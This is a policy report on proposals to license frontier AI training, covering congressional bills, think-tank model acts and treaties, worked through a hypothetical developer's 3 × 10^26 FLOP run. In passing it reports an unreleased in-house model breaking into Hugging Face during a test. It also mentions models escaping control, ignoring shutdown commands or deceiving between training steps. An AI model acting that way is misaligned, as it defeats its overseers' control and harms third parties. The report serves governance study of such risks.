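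In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary on the June draft, Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but found a gap in its audit provisions. The government could penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, he wrote, but it was unclear whether a developer would have to act on a bad finding. He preferred that Congress write a clear power into the statute rather than leave an agency to improvise a rule that a court might strike down.

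The strongest power in the July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary would first have to make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, although a provisional order would need only a preliminary determination. According to PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, a provisional order could last about 45 days, and a final order, which the secretary could renew, up to 90 days. Willfully defying an order could bring ten years in prison.

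If Commerce suspended Larkfield's run on 10 May and let the order lapse 45 days later, training would resume around 24 June with 34 days left and finish in late July instead of mid-June. During the suspension, the order would restrict Larkfield about as much as a refused license. Before training starts on 1 March, however, Commerce would find the power hard to use. *The Frontier Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On its own, that definition would cover Larkfield's model only after the run had passed a third of its planned 3 × 10^26 operations, in early April. Commerce would also have to show that the model posed a "present or impending" risk, which is hard to do when the model exists only as a plan. The act therefore doesn't require approval before training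 or release, though it lets the government interrupt both.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day, is narrower. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if their operator offers them to others and took in at least $500 million in revenue from them in the previous year. Incidents during structured testing would not count. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill would probably not have covered that incident, because it began inside a test of an unreleased model.

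### The Senate talks

Senate leaders meanwhile negotiated over a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the talks. Sources told Reuters that developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, that the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court (summarized in Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Negotiators were still arguing over who should run the safety tests.

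The version described in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. Combined with a power to block release, this would come close to a deployment license, except that a developer could release its model unless the government objected, instead of having to wait for approval. Nothing reported from the talks would have required approval before training.

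The senators published no text. As of 29 September, it was unclear whether they could even introduce a bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

In October, Anthropic offered lawmakers an audit-based draft. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, it would let a judge halt a model at the Commerce Department's request if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of death or serious injury to over 50 people, or of damage worth over $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development or use. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

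### A pause and a charter

Only the proposals furthest from the center of Congress would clearly stop a developer from training without the government's consent. The strictest is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that its pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is roughly the estimated size of the training run for GPT-4, which Blumenthal and Hawley used as their example in 2023. Larkfield's run would be thirty times the limit.

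During the pause, the bill would work as a ban, because no agency would yet exist to give permission. After that, its effect would depend on the rules the new agency wrote. Sanders and Casar say the agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands. People who evade the bill's limits could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty."

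In March, Sanders had tried a less direct method, a halt on data centers, which his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presents as a pause in AI development. The halt would limit where companies could do future training, but it would not require permission for any run.

The proposal most like the 2023 framework is Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which she released on 1 October 2026 and modeled on the oversight of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress itself would have to authorize any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, while a new federal authority would charter smaller companies. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would also have to be shown to be safe in isolated government testing facilities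 before release.

If Larkfield needed a charter to operate, it would also need one to train lawfully. The charter would therefore act as a training license for the company, and a separate review at release would cover the individual model, but nobody would approve the March run itself. Jayapal's plan would also forbid companies from owning both AI systems and AI infrastructure and require union and public-interest seats on their boards, so a member of Congress might oppose it for reasons unrelated to safety. It is still a framework, not a bill, and it does not define "AI company", a gap it shares with Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 page.

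### The White House

President Trump's administration has opposed binding rules for AI developers, including some much weaker than a license. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate's Republicans that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the state senate.

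The position wavered after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Bullock writes that senior officials considered mandatory licensing before release, like the Food and Drug Administration's. But the June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement for developing or releasing models. Then on 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. In practice Anthropic had to withdraw it from everyone, and CNA reports that the company's most advanced models stayed suspended for nearly three weeks.

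Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime, imposed without due process and under powers that Congress had not designed for AI. It worked more like a product recall, since the model was already public. But it complicates the claim that the United States has chosen to do without licensing. An administration that had formally ruled out mandatory permits stopped a model when it became alarmed, and the company had no published standard to meet.

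By September the White House had returned to its earlier position. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against stifling innovation. After the election, National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* still described the administration as opposed to binding safety mandates.

### Why Congress turned to tests, audits and lawsuits

Part of the explanation is that a licensing agency needs a standard to apply, and in 2023 nobody could supply one. CSET made that point at the time, and the 2025 bill addresses the problem by requiring tests first. Members who eventually want licensing can vote for a testing program, and so can members who hope the results will show that licensing is unnecessary.

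Congress could also draw on existing state laws for audits and transparency, but no state had written a training license. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Bullock notes that parts of the June House draft copied California's wording almost exactly. The state laws gave Republicans a reason to negotiate, too. Obernolte had long wanted a federal law that would override state AI rules, and he accepted new duties for developers in exchange.

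Liability gained support because the 2026 break-ins had identifiable victims, and because a right to sue is easier to explain after a hacking incident than a permit system. A right to sue also leaves companies free to train whatever they like. Trahan's CLAIM Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable when their systems do something that would be unlawful if a person did it. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, so it does not replace the preventive check that Altman and Matheny asked for. A company also could not pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets.

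The number of votes needed to pass a law may have mattered as much as any argument. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The November election gave Democrats 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, by the count of Lau and colleagues. Even if every Democrat supported licensing, they would need four Republican senators to end debate, and eleven Republican senators and about thirty House Republicans to override a veto. Licensing and chartering are among the questions that divide Democrats, according to the *National Law Review*, which expects bipartisan measures such as the FRONTIER Act to have better chances.

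Their likely committee leaders are not proposing to require permission before training either. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Cruz told reporters in November that he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor of the Sanders–Casar bill, would go further than Cantwell. Crowell & Moring, citing news reports, say his own bill would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems.

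Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act is the most concrete work under way. Her outline of 19 November would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. That removes much of what Obernolte had bargained for, and he had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month. The new version would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The government would learn more about how companies train their models but would still have no power to approve a run beforehand. By late November Trahan had not released the bill's text.

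## How would a licensing agency work under the think-tank drafts?

Blumenthal and Hawley's one-page framework didn't say who would judge an application or how long a decision would take. Several groups outside Congress have written longer drafts that settle such details, but the drafts differ widely. One would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and another only those above 10^27. The group that wrote the most detailed bill dropped its training permit a year later.

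### The 2024 model act

The Center for AI Policy, which had supported the senators' framework, released the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act on 9 April 2024 as model legislation, a complete bill that members of Congress could introduce or copy from. In the announcement, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the group's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that private companies lack the right incentives to deal with the danger fully on their own.

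The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by a presidential appointee whom the Senate would have to confirm. Its senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB* (2024), went through the bill section by section. It sorts AI systems into four levels of concern:

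- Low concern: at first, any system whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP. The developer has no duties.
- Medium concern: at first, any system at or above 10^24 FLOP that does not belong in a higher level. The developer registers its plan and tests the system every month.
- High concern: any system with an ability that could pose a major security risk, or with abilities at or very near the frontier. The developer needs permits.
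- Extremely high concern: a level for the agency to define within 12 months of the law's passage, with requirements for deployment to follow within 30 months.

The 10^24 line is therefore a threshold for registration, not for a license. The developer of a medium-concern system tells the agency who is training it, where, for what purpose and the maximum computation it will use, and then starts. If the system scores 80% on any of the act's benchmarks in a monthly test, it counts as high-concern, and the developer must stop and report. A run could begin lawfully without a license and need one halfway through. Mowshowitz also noticed that the registration form includes a request for the system's final benchmark scores, even though developers submit it before training begins.

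High-concern systems would need separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment. Existing systems would be exempt. Products such as self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection, search engines and image generators could use a fast track, with a form of less than two pages. Mowshowitz thinks the fast track should depend on a system's abilities, since an image generator can do alarming things whatever its stated purpose. Jules Robins, who also read the bill, raised a related concern that a developer might train a model for one narrow job, such as predicting supply and demand, and find that the job required broad knowledge of the world.

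### Larkfield's applications

Larkfield's run would use 3 × 10^26 operations, which is probably close enough to the frontier for the agency to class the model as high-concern before it was trained. Suppose the company applies for its hardware and training permits on 1 October, five months before the run.

For the hardware permit, which covers a particular cluster of chips, Larkfield describes how it checks the identity of customers who rent time on the cluster and how it protects the machines against hackers and thieves. For the training permit, it submits a schedule, a maximum amount of computation, a plan to prevent the model from escaping during training, and a list of who in the company and the government will receive which information during the run. It must also forecast the model's abilities and explain what it will do if the forecast is wrong.

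Three randomly chosen human judges, whom the bill calls "AI Judges", score each application with the help of private technical evaluators. They have 60 days, so Larkfield should hear by 30 November. The panel can approve the application, refuse it, ask for revisions or attach conditions such as outside audits, limits on computation or compulsory insurance. If every revision started a new 60-day period, Larkfield could resubmit on 15 December and still get an answer by 13 February. A second resubmission on 20 February would push the decision to 21 April, seven weeks after the planned start. The drafters allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the staff to meet its deadline.

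Larkfield will possess weights as soon as it saves its first checkpoint, so it would probably want the weights permit before March too. In deciding whether to grant that permit, the agency considers protection against theft, whether only permit holders have access, and how dangerous the weights are, which no one could know in February.

Training ends on 13 June. After two weeks of testing, Larkfield applies for a deployment permit on 27 June, and a decision is due on 26 August, six days before the planned release. The judges look for evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", meaning that it keeps to its intended behavior under plausible conditions, and for plans to trace, monitor and shut it down. They also consider whether it could copy itself or help with biological weapons or hacking. A single request for revisions would delay the release.

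Each permit covers one specific thing, so changes lead to more applications. If Larkfield adds another hall of chips in January, it needs a new hardware permit. If it decides in April to train the model to handle video, which its original application didn't include, it needs a new training permit. Selling the model to hospitals as well as software companies might count as a substantial change of users and require another deployment permit. An updated version in December could need three more permits, for training, weights and deployment. If the agency treated all of these changes as substantial, Larkfield would file ten applications in about fifteen months.

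If the panel refused, Larkfield could go to a permanent appeal board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Training despite a refusal would be a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without ever having a permit would be a misdemeanor, punishable by six months to a year. Mowshowitz dislikes the incentive this creates because a company expecting a refusal would risk far less by not applying.

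The government could still suspend Larkfield's permit in an emergency. The President could declare one for up to a year over an AI-related threat to national security, and only Congress could extend it. During that time the government could also seize model weights or halt frontier AI work altogether.

### Discretion and repeated applications

Mowshowitz supports the bill's basic design, including permits for the most capable models. His main worry is that a company could meet every written requirement and still be refused. The bill lists subjects for the judges to score but mostly leaves the passing standard to the agency, which would revise its criteria at least once a year. The scores also depend on the applicant's reputation, resources and record of forecasting capabilities. Officials could use these factors to reject someone they dislike (he mentions Elon Musk) or a new company with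 no record. A developer might build an enormous cluster before learning whether its score was high enough.

He would turn more of the criteria into fixed requirements but does not think rules can replace judgment entirely. Lawyers for a reckless developer could satisfy the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. A regime without discretion would have to be much stricter with everyone to guard against such a company.

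He understands why a permit should cover one model and not whatever the company builds next, but he worries more about how repeated applications would work in practice. The wording doesn't make clear what counts as a new feature, and he wonders whether a new button in a chat window would qualify. The scheme works only if officials approve trivial changes with little review and examine dangerous ones quickly, and he doubts that a government agency would do both well.

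He also thinks the appeals protect against the wrong mistake. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because convicting an innocent person is the worse error. For dangerous AI, the worse error is approving the model, yet the bill gives the company several chances to win. Because panels are random, a company could also resubmit and hope for more lenient judges. Robins was more satisfied because a second official inside the agency could challenge its head for not being cautious enough.

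The agency's rulemaking powers drew the sharpest criticism. When Congress strikes down a federal rule, the agency normally cannot issue substantially the same rule again. Under the model act, a rule would count as different if one important threshold or consequence changed by at least 20%. If Congress rejected a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the agency could set a new one at 1.2 × 10^24. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally opposes new regulation of technology, saw this section as an attempt to avoid checks by Congress and the courts. Mowshowitz defends much of the section but would delete the 20% provision. He dismisses the complaint by Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute that the whole scheme is an unconstitutional prior restraint.

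Mowshowitz asked someone with political experience to read the bill. That reader thought it was professionally drafted but objected to creating a new agency, because an existing one would already have the staff and enforcement machinery. Mowshowitz considers the question open, since a new agency might move faster and attract better technical experts. He was more confident that some of the thresholds, including 10^24, were too low.

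### What changed in the 2025 version

A year later the center replaced the bill with the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which would require a permit for deployment. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), a developer would first need independent auditors to certify that its safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. A small federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit and could demand further safeguards before issuing the permit. Larkfield would file one main application, in the summer, and would not need approval for its March training run.

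The new act also covers fewer companies. It exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training, possibly including Larkfield. If Larkfield's cluster equals 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and each chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, 104 days of training would cost about $620 million. At that cost, a run using three times the 10^26 FLOP threshold in most American proposals could fall outside the law.

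The 2025 version replaced the hardware permits with minimum security standards for the largest data centers and checks on their customers. Wholesalers would report sales of 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter. The 2024 act would have let private parties sue under strict liability, without having to prove carelessness, but the 2025 version would let groups of private plaintiffs sue only after suffering at least $1 billion in tangible damage. The federal government could still sue on the public's behalf.

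The reason was largely political. In a 2025 appeal for donations, Green-Lowe described the revision as "more Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucrats and administrative law. He reported that congressional staff responded to talk of a ban or pause with blank stares, while proposing mandatory audits led to further meetings and invitations to edit bills. He conceded that a global moratorium would probably protect people better if it could be enacted and enforced.

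He also argued that if the law required an audit and the government could block a release over a poor one, outside evaluators could insist on proper access. Developers already hire them, but they have little bargaining power and often get little time with an unfinished version of the model. Mandatory audits would strengthen testing of finished models but give up the protections of a training permit. The permit would not have covered the in-house model that broke into Hugging Face, and the act's emergency powers, which apply when a system is causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control, could have been used only during the incident, if at all.

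The FRONTIER Act keeps a weaker form of the audit idea, under which a very large developer could release a model without first getting a good assessment from its licensed auditor.

### Gladstone's action plan and *A Narrow Path*

Gladstone AI, a small American company that advises the government on AI risk, wrote *Defense in Depth*, an action plan for the State Department, in February 2024. Its "lines of effort" start with temporary safeguards and end with international rules. The fourth is legislation, including a new federal agency with licensing powers. The Center for AI Policy presented its 2024 act as corresponding to that fourth line in *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), an introduction to the bill dated 11 March, but noted that it did not necessarily agree with everything in the 284-page plan.

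Under Gladstone's plan, developers would need a license to train and deploy models above one level of computation, and nobody could train above a second, higher level. The agency would set both levels. As an example, Gladstone suggested that the upper limit might be just above the computation used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. With that limit, Larkfield's run, at more than ten times the estimated size of GPT-4's, would be illegal however good its safety plan. The company also proposed criminal and civil liability, and urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. The State Department paid for the plan but did not adopt it as policy.

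*A Narrow Path*, which the London advocacy group ControlAI published in October 2024, has the broader goal of preventing anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. A national regulator would issue separate licenses to companies that train frontier models, operators of large computing clusters, and businesses that build applications on the models. The plan would also ban some kinds of AI, such as systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of their environment.

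A separate license for computing gives the regulator a second company to oversee. If Larkfield rented its cluster, the cluster's owner would risk its own license by hosting an unapproved run, so it would have a reason to ask for Larkfield's permit. The 2024 model act similarly has separate permits for hardware and training.

### The Cambridge blueprint

*AI Regulation*, a 2023 blueprint by University of Cambridge researcher Shahar Avin, presents licensing as a flowchart. It would apply to the few teams able to build the largest models, fewer than 1% of developers. First, the company supplying the computing would have to turn away any developer on a sanctions list. If the model's expected abilities posed a high risk, the developer would then need permission to train it, either from a national regulator or through a recognized peer review process. Training a model of very high risk would be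 a serious crime.

The law Avin describes would ban all unlicensed training of the models it covers, but would impose criminal liability only for models of very high risk. Larkfield might therefore face prison or only an administrative penalty for the same run, depending on how risky the model was judged to be before it existed.

After receiving permission, Larkfield would first train a small version, called a "minimal viable model", and send it to outside evaluators. If the model behaved dangerously in an unexpected way, Larkfield would stop, tell the regulator and publish a warning to other developers. Otherwise it would train larger versions step by step, submitting checkpoints along the way. After release, Larkfield would have exclusive use of the model for some years, as with a drug patent. An audit would then determine whether the model should become open source or pass to a national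 or international body for safekeeping.

Avin lists what his scheme does not cover, including deceptive behavior that emerges without warning between two training steps and that testing at each step would miss. When he assessed governments' preparations, he marked auditors and red-team experts as "In Progress", and the regulator, the licenses, the thresholds for each category of risk and the ability to detect unlicensed runs as "Not Started".

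### A license below a cap

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, proposes licensing AI systems only below a fixed cap on computing power. The appendixes to his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* rate systems on autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers could freely train a system strong in one of these, but would have to register a system strong in two. For a system strong in all three, they would need a national authority to approve a safety and security plan before training, and approval of a safety case before deployment. Systems that exceed 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 operations per second when running, would be prohibited until governments agree to lift the cap.

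An earlier table from the Future of Life Institute (2023) used computation at a lower level, with 10^26 FLOP as the trigger for its third category of risk. Aguirre's approval tier has no computation threshold, so a regulator would have to decide from the plans whether Larkfield's model would be autonomous, general and intelligent enough to need approval. In the essay's examples, GPT-4 was strong only in generality.

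Aguirre's total for a training run includes the computation used to prepare data and to train any other model that produced the training data or served as a teacher. It excludes failed trial models that people discard. Larkfield's 3 × 10^26 run seems well under the limit. But if Larkfield made its practice problems with an older model that had taken 8 × 10^26 operations to train, the total would be 1.1 × 10^27 and the run would be illegal.

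Aguirre suggests that the President could begin by asking companies to stop any new run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year, developers would have to register every run above 10^25 FLOP. Chips in large, fast clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue working. An international agency could later raise or lower the limits. He would also make developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems strictly liable for harm, and hold executives personally liable for gross negligence. Developers could escape strict liability by showing that a system was small, narrow, passive or safe.

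### A treaty with a much lower limit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they work, has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. At 10^24 FLOP, the 2024 model act would have required only registration and monthly tests. Larkfield's run would use 300 times the treaty's limit. Smaller models that were already public when the proposal appeared also exceeded the limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

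Scher and colleagues reject licensing for frontier models because nobody, regulators included, knows how to make advanced AI share human values. On that view, no evidence Larkfield could supply in February would justify approval. Supporters of licensing must believe that regulators can recognize an acceptably safe run at some scale beyond today's models. Scher and colleagues respond that nobody knows which scale is dangerous, so the limit should be set conservatively. They add that better algorithms will make a model trained with 10^24 operations more capable each year.

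The treaty would still license smaller training runs. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need the authorities' approval and would have to train under monitoring. Anyone repeating GPT-3's training, for example, would have to apply. No one could keep more computing power outside monitored buildings than 16 H100 chips provide, which is about $500,000 worth of hardware. People could go on using existing AI models.

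The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, which none of the licensing drafts attempts on that scale. Without such a restriction, developers could keep improving their models within the limit on computation. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement. Members could pressure holdouts with sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, disrupt a forbidden project.

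Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A national training license has the same weakness, because refusing Larkfield a license would not stop a rival abroad. However, they acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI abilities and America's technological lead, and might expose secrets to inspectors. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap (2023)* had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

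### What became of the drafts

| Draft | Trigger | Stage that needs permission | Who decides | Penalties and emergency powers | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Registration from 10^24 FLOP; permits for dangerous or near-frontier systems | Hardware, training, weights, deployment | Panels of three judges, then an appeal board and the courts | Up to 25 years in prison; emergency halt for up to a year | The center replaced it in 2025 |
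| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | General-purpose systems whose developers spend at least $1 billion on training | Deployment | Private auditors, then a federal office | Civil liability; emergency intervention, with compensation for innocent parties | Its sponsor ran out of money |
| Gladstone AI, 2024 | Levels of computation that the agency would set | Training and deployment, with a ban above the upper level | New federal agency | Criminal and civil liability; emergency powers | Congress created no such agency |
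| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Frontier models and large clusters | Training, computing and applications | National regulator | Loss of license; outright bans on some systems | No government adopted it |
| Avin, 2023 | Expected abilities | Training, with outside checks at later stages | National regulator or peer review | Crime to train very-high-risk models; a halt after unexpected behavior | The licensing steps had not started |
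| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | Strong autonomy, generality and intelligence; ban above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP per second | Training and deployment | National authority, later an international agency | Strict and personal liability; pause at the President's request | No government adopted it |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Approval from 10^22 FLOP; ban above 10^24 | Training | Coalition led by the United States and China | Sanctions, visa bans and disruption of forbidden projects | Remains a draft |

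The 2024 model act never came to a vote. When the Center for AI Policy released it, Politico Pro reported that it had no sponsors in Congress, according to *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. The center hoped that offices would borrow parts of its work. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) describes the second version of the act as ambitious by the standards of Congress but close to the minimum needed for protection. The center has since ended most of its operations for lack of funds, though it still offers to review legislation.

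In 2026 the executive branch began to influence model releases without any of these laws. Sam Altman announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 would start as a limited preview at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes this as formalizing government approval of frontier model releases. OpenAI agreed voluntarily, but the center argues that it had taken note of what the government did to Anthropic. Under the 2024 model act, OpenAI could have expected a decision within 60 days and appealed a refusal. The act would also have required the company to apply before training GPT-5.6, when the government could still have stopped OpenAI from building it.

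## Which training runs would need a license, and how would unlicensed ones be found?

Under a licensing law, a developer has to know before starting a training run whether the run needs a license. Most proposals use a compute threshold to decide this, although they disagree about the number. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues in detail for using compute as a first filter, but not as a measure of danger.

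### Why proposals use computation

Larkfield can calculate the size of its run from its plans. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 2 trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × (2 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^26 operations. Larkfield has budgeted another 6 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, for a total of 3 × 10^26.

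An outsider can check the figure for total computation after training without seeing Larkfield's model, architecture or data. The owner of the cluster knows how many chips Larkfield used, what type they were and for how long. Multiplying the chip-hours by the chips' working speed gives the approximate total.

Computation is also a rough guide to what a model can do. Scaling laws, which researchers fit to earlier training runs, relate computation to a model's prediction error. Models with lower error are usually more capable, and more capable models usually pose more risk. Heim and Koessler call computation a very crude proxy for risk because these relationships are imprecise. Abilities can jump while error falls smoothly, and the harm a model does depends partly on who wants to misuse it and how well others can defend themselves. A specialized model can also be powerful with very little computation.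 Pistillo and colleagues cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which was trained in a few weeks on 16 of Google's chips.

Better measures of risk exist, but a regulator could not use them before a training run begins. Tests for dangerous abilities need a model that is at least partly trained, and nobody can count a model's users before its release. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law that applied only once a model had shown a dangerous ability would also discourage developers from looking for one.

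Heim and Koessler would use a threshold to decide which developers must notify the government, assess their models and secure them. Most other restrictions would depend on what the assessments found. They argue that crude measures should trigger only light duties, and that stricter duties call for higher thresholds. A training license is a strict duty because the developer has to wait for approval before training. A legislature that followed their advice would set a higher threshold for a license than for notification, and officials would not refuse a run merely because it was large.

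### How many chips a run needs

Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. In a large cluster it might do about 4 × 10^14 operations of useful work per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the number of chip-days (one chip working for one day) in a run of 10^26 FLOP is:

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million

| Size of run | Chip-days | On 1,000 chips | On 30,000 chips | On 200,000 chips |
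|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 days | 1 day | 3.5 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | 290 days | 10 days | 1.4 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 8 years | 96 days | 2 weeks |
| 10^27 FLOP | 29 million | 79 years | 2.6 years | 145 days |

Nobody could secretly do a training run of 10^26 FLOP with a few racks of chips. On 30,000 chips it would take about 96 days, so a regulator who received monthly reports would have time to notice and step in. The site would draw around 40 megawatts, assuming each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, uses about 1.4 kilowatts.

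On 200,000 chips the same run would take about two weeks and could finish before the next monthly report. The site would draw around 280 megawatts, which would make it far more conspicuous, but its owner might have good reasons to run it at full power all year. So officials would have to know about the cluster, and probably monitor it, before the run began. President Biden's 2023 order partly did this by requiring reports on clusters with a peak of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Its cluster rule would not have covered the site with 30,000 chips, although the developer would still have had to report the run itself.

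A lower threshold is much harder to enforce. Someone with 1,000 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month, and far more organizations have 1,000 chips than have 30,000.

The conversion from chips to FLOP is also imprecise. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, assuming $1.80 an hour for an H100. That is 1.6 million chip-days, which would require each chip to do nearly twice as much useful work as in the table. A bill for 2 million chip-days could therefore mean a run of 7 × 10^25 operations or one of 1.2 × 10^26. Larkfield's run would be over 10^26 on either assumption, but a company near the threshold could dispute its efficiency, and the regulator would need its technical records to decide.

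### Better algorithms and smaller models

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so developers can build more capable models each year without crossing a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing behind AI, concluded in 2025 that abilities appearing at the frontier are likely to be widely available in less than a year. It based this on how closely open models small enough to run on a personal computer trailed frontier models. Requiring a license at this threshold might therefore delay a dangerous ability, but it would not stop smaller developers from reproducing it later.

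One remedy is to count "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law might set the limit at the equivalent of 10^26 operations using 2023 algorithms. Pistillo and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, and the result depends on which performance test the calculation uses.

The alternative is to let the agency move the threshold, but the right direction may be unclear. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it, such as evidence that models of a certain size pose little danger, or falling computing prices that put many small developers above the threshold. By one estimate they cite, the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that Congress could let an agency change the threshold first and take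 public comments afterwards. A fixed review schedule would also help, since federal agencies are more likely to review a rule when the law sets a clear interval.

Developers can also get around a threshold through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Larkfield could use answers from its licensed model to train a second one with 5 × 10^25 operations. Whether the second model needs a license depends on whether the law counts the computation that went into the first. A competitor could train a model on answers bought from Larkfield's public service, and that run might be too small for anyone to report.

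OpenAI's smaller models suggest that a capable model can be trained with less compute than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release. They think it unlikely that training the mini models took more than 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI thinks it probably took fewer than 10^25. A developer could also evade the threshold by training several models just below it and combining their outputs, as Pistillo and colleagues discuss.

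### Reinforcement learning and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about six months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was better at useful tasks such as coding, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it was probably trained with less computation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that pretraining alone would have taken 10^27 operations if OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern of growth.

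Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for everything after it. New reinforcement learning methods then made the later stages far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI faced strong competition and did not have time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller one.

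A compute trigger works badly in such a case because the more capable model came from the smaller run. It is also unclear whether either run passed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, but later guessed that it cost only slightly less to train than xAI's Grok 4, at around $500 million. That cost would suggest a run well above 10^26.

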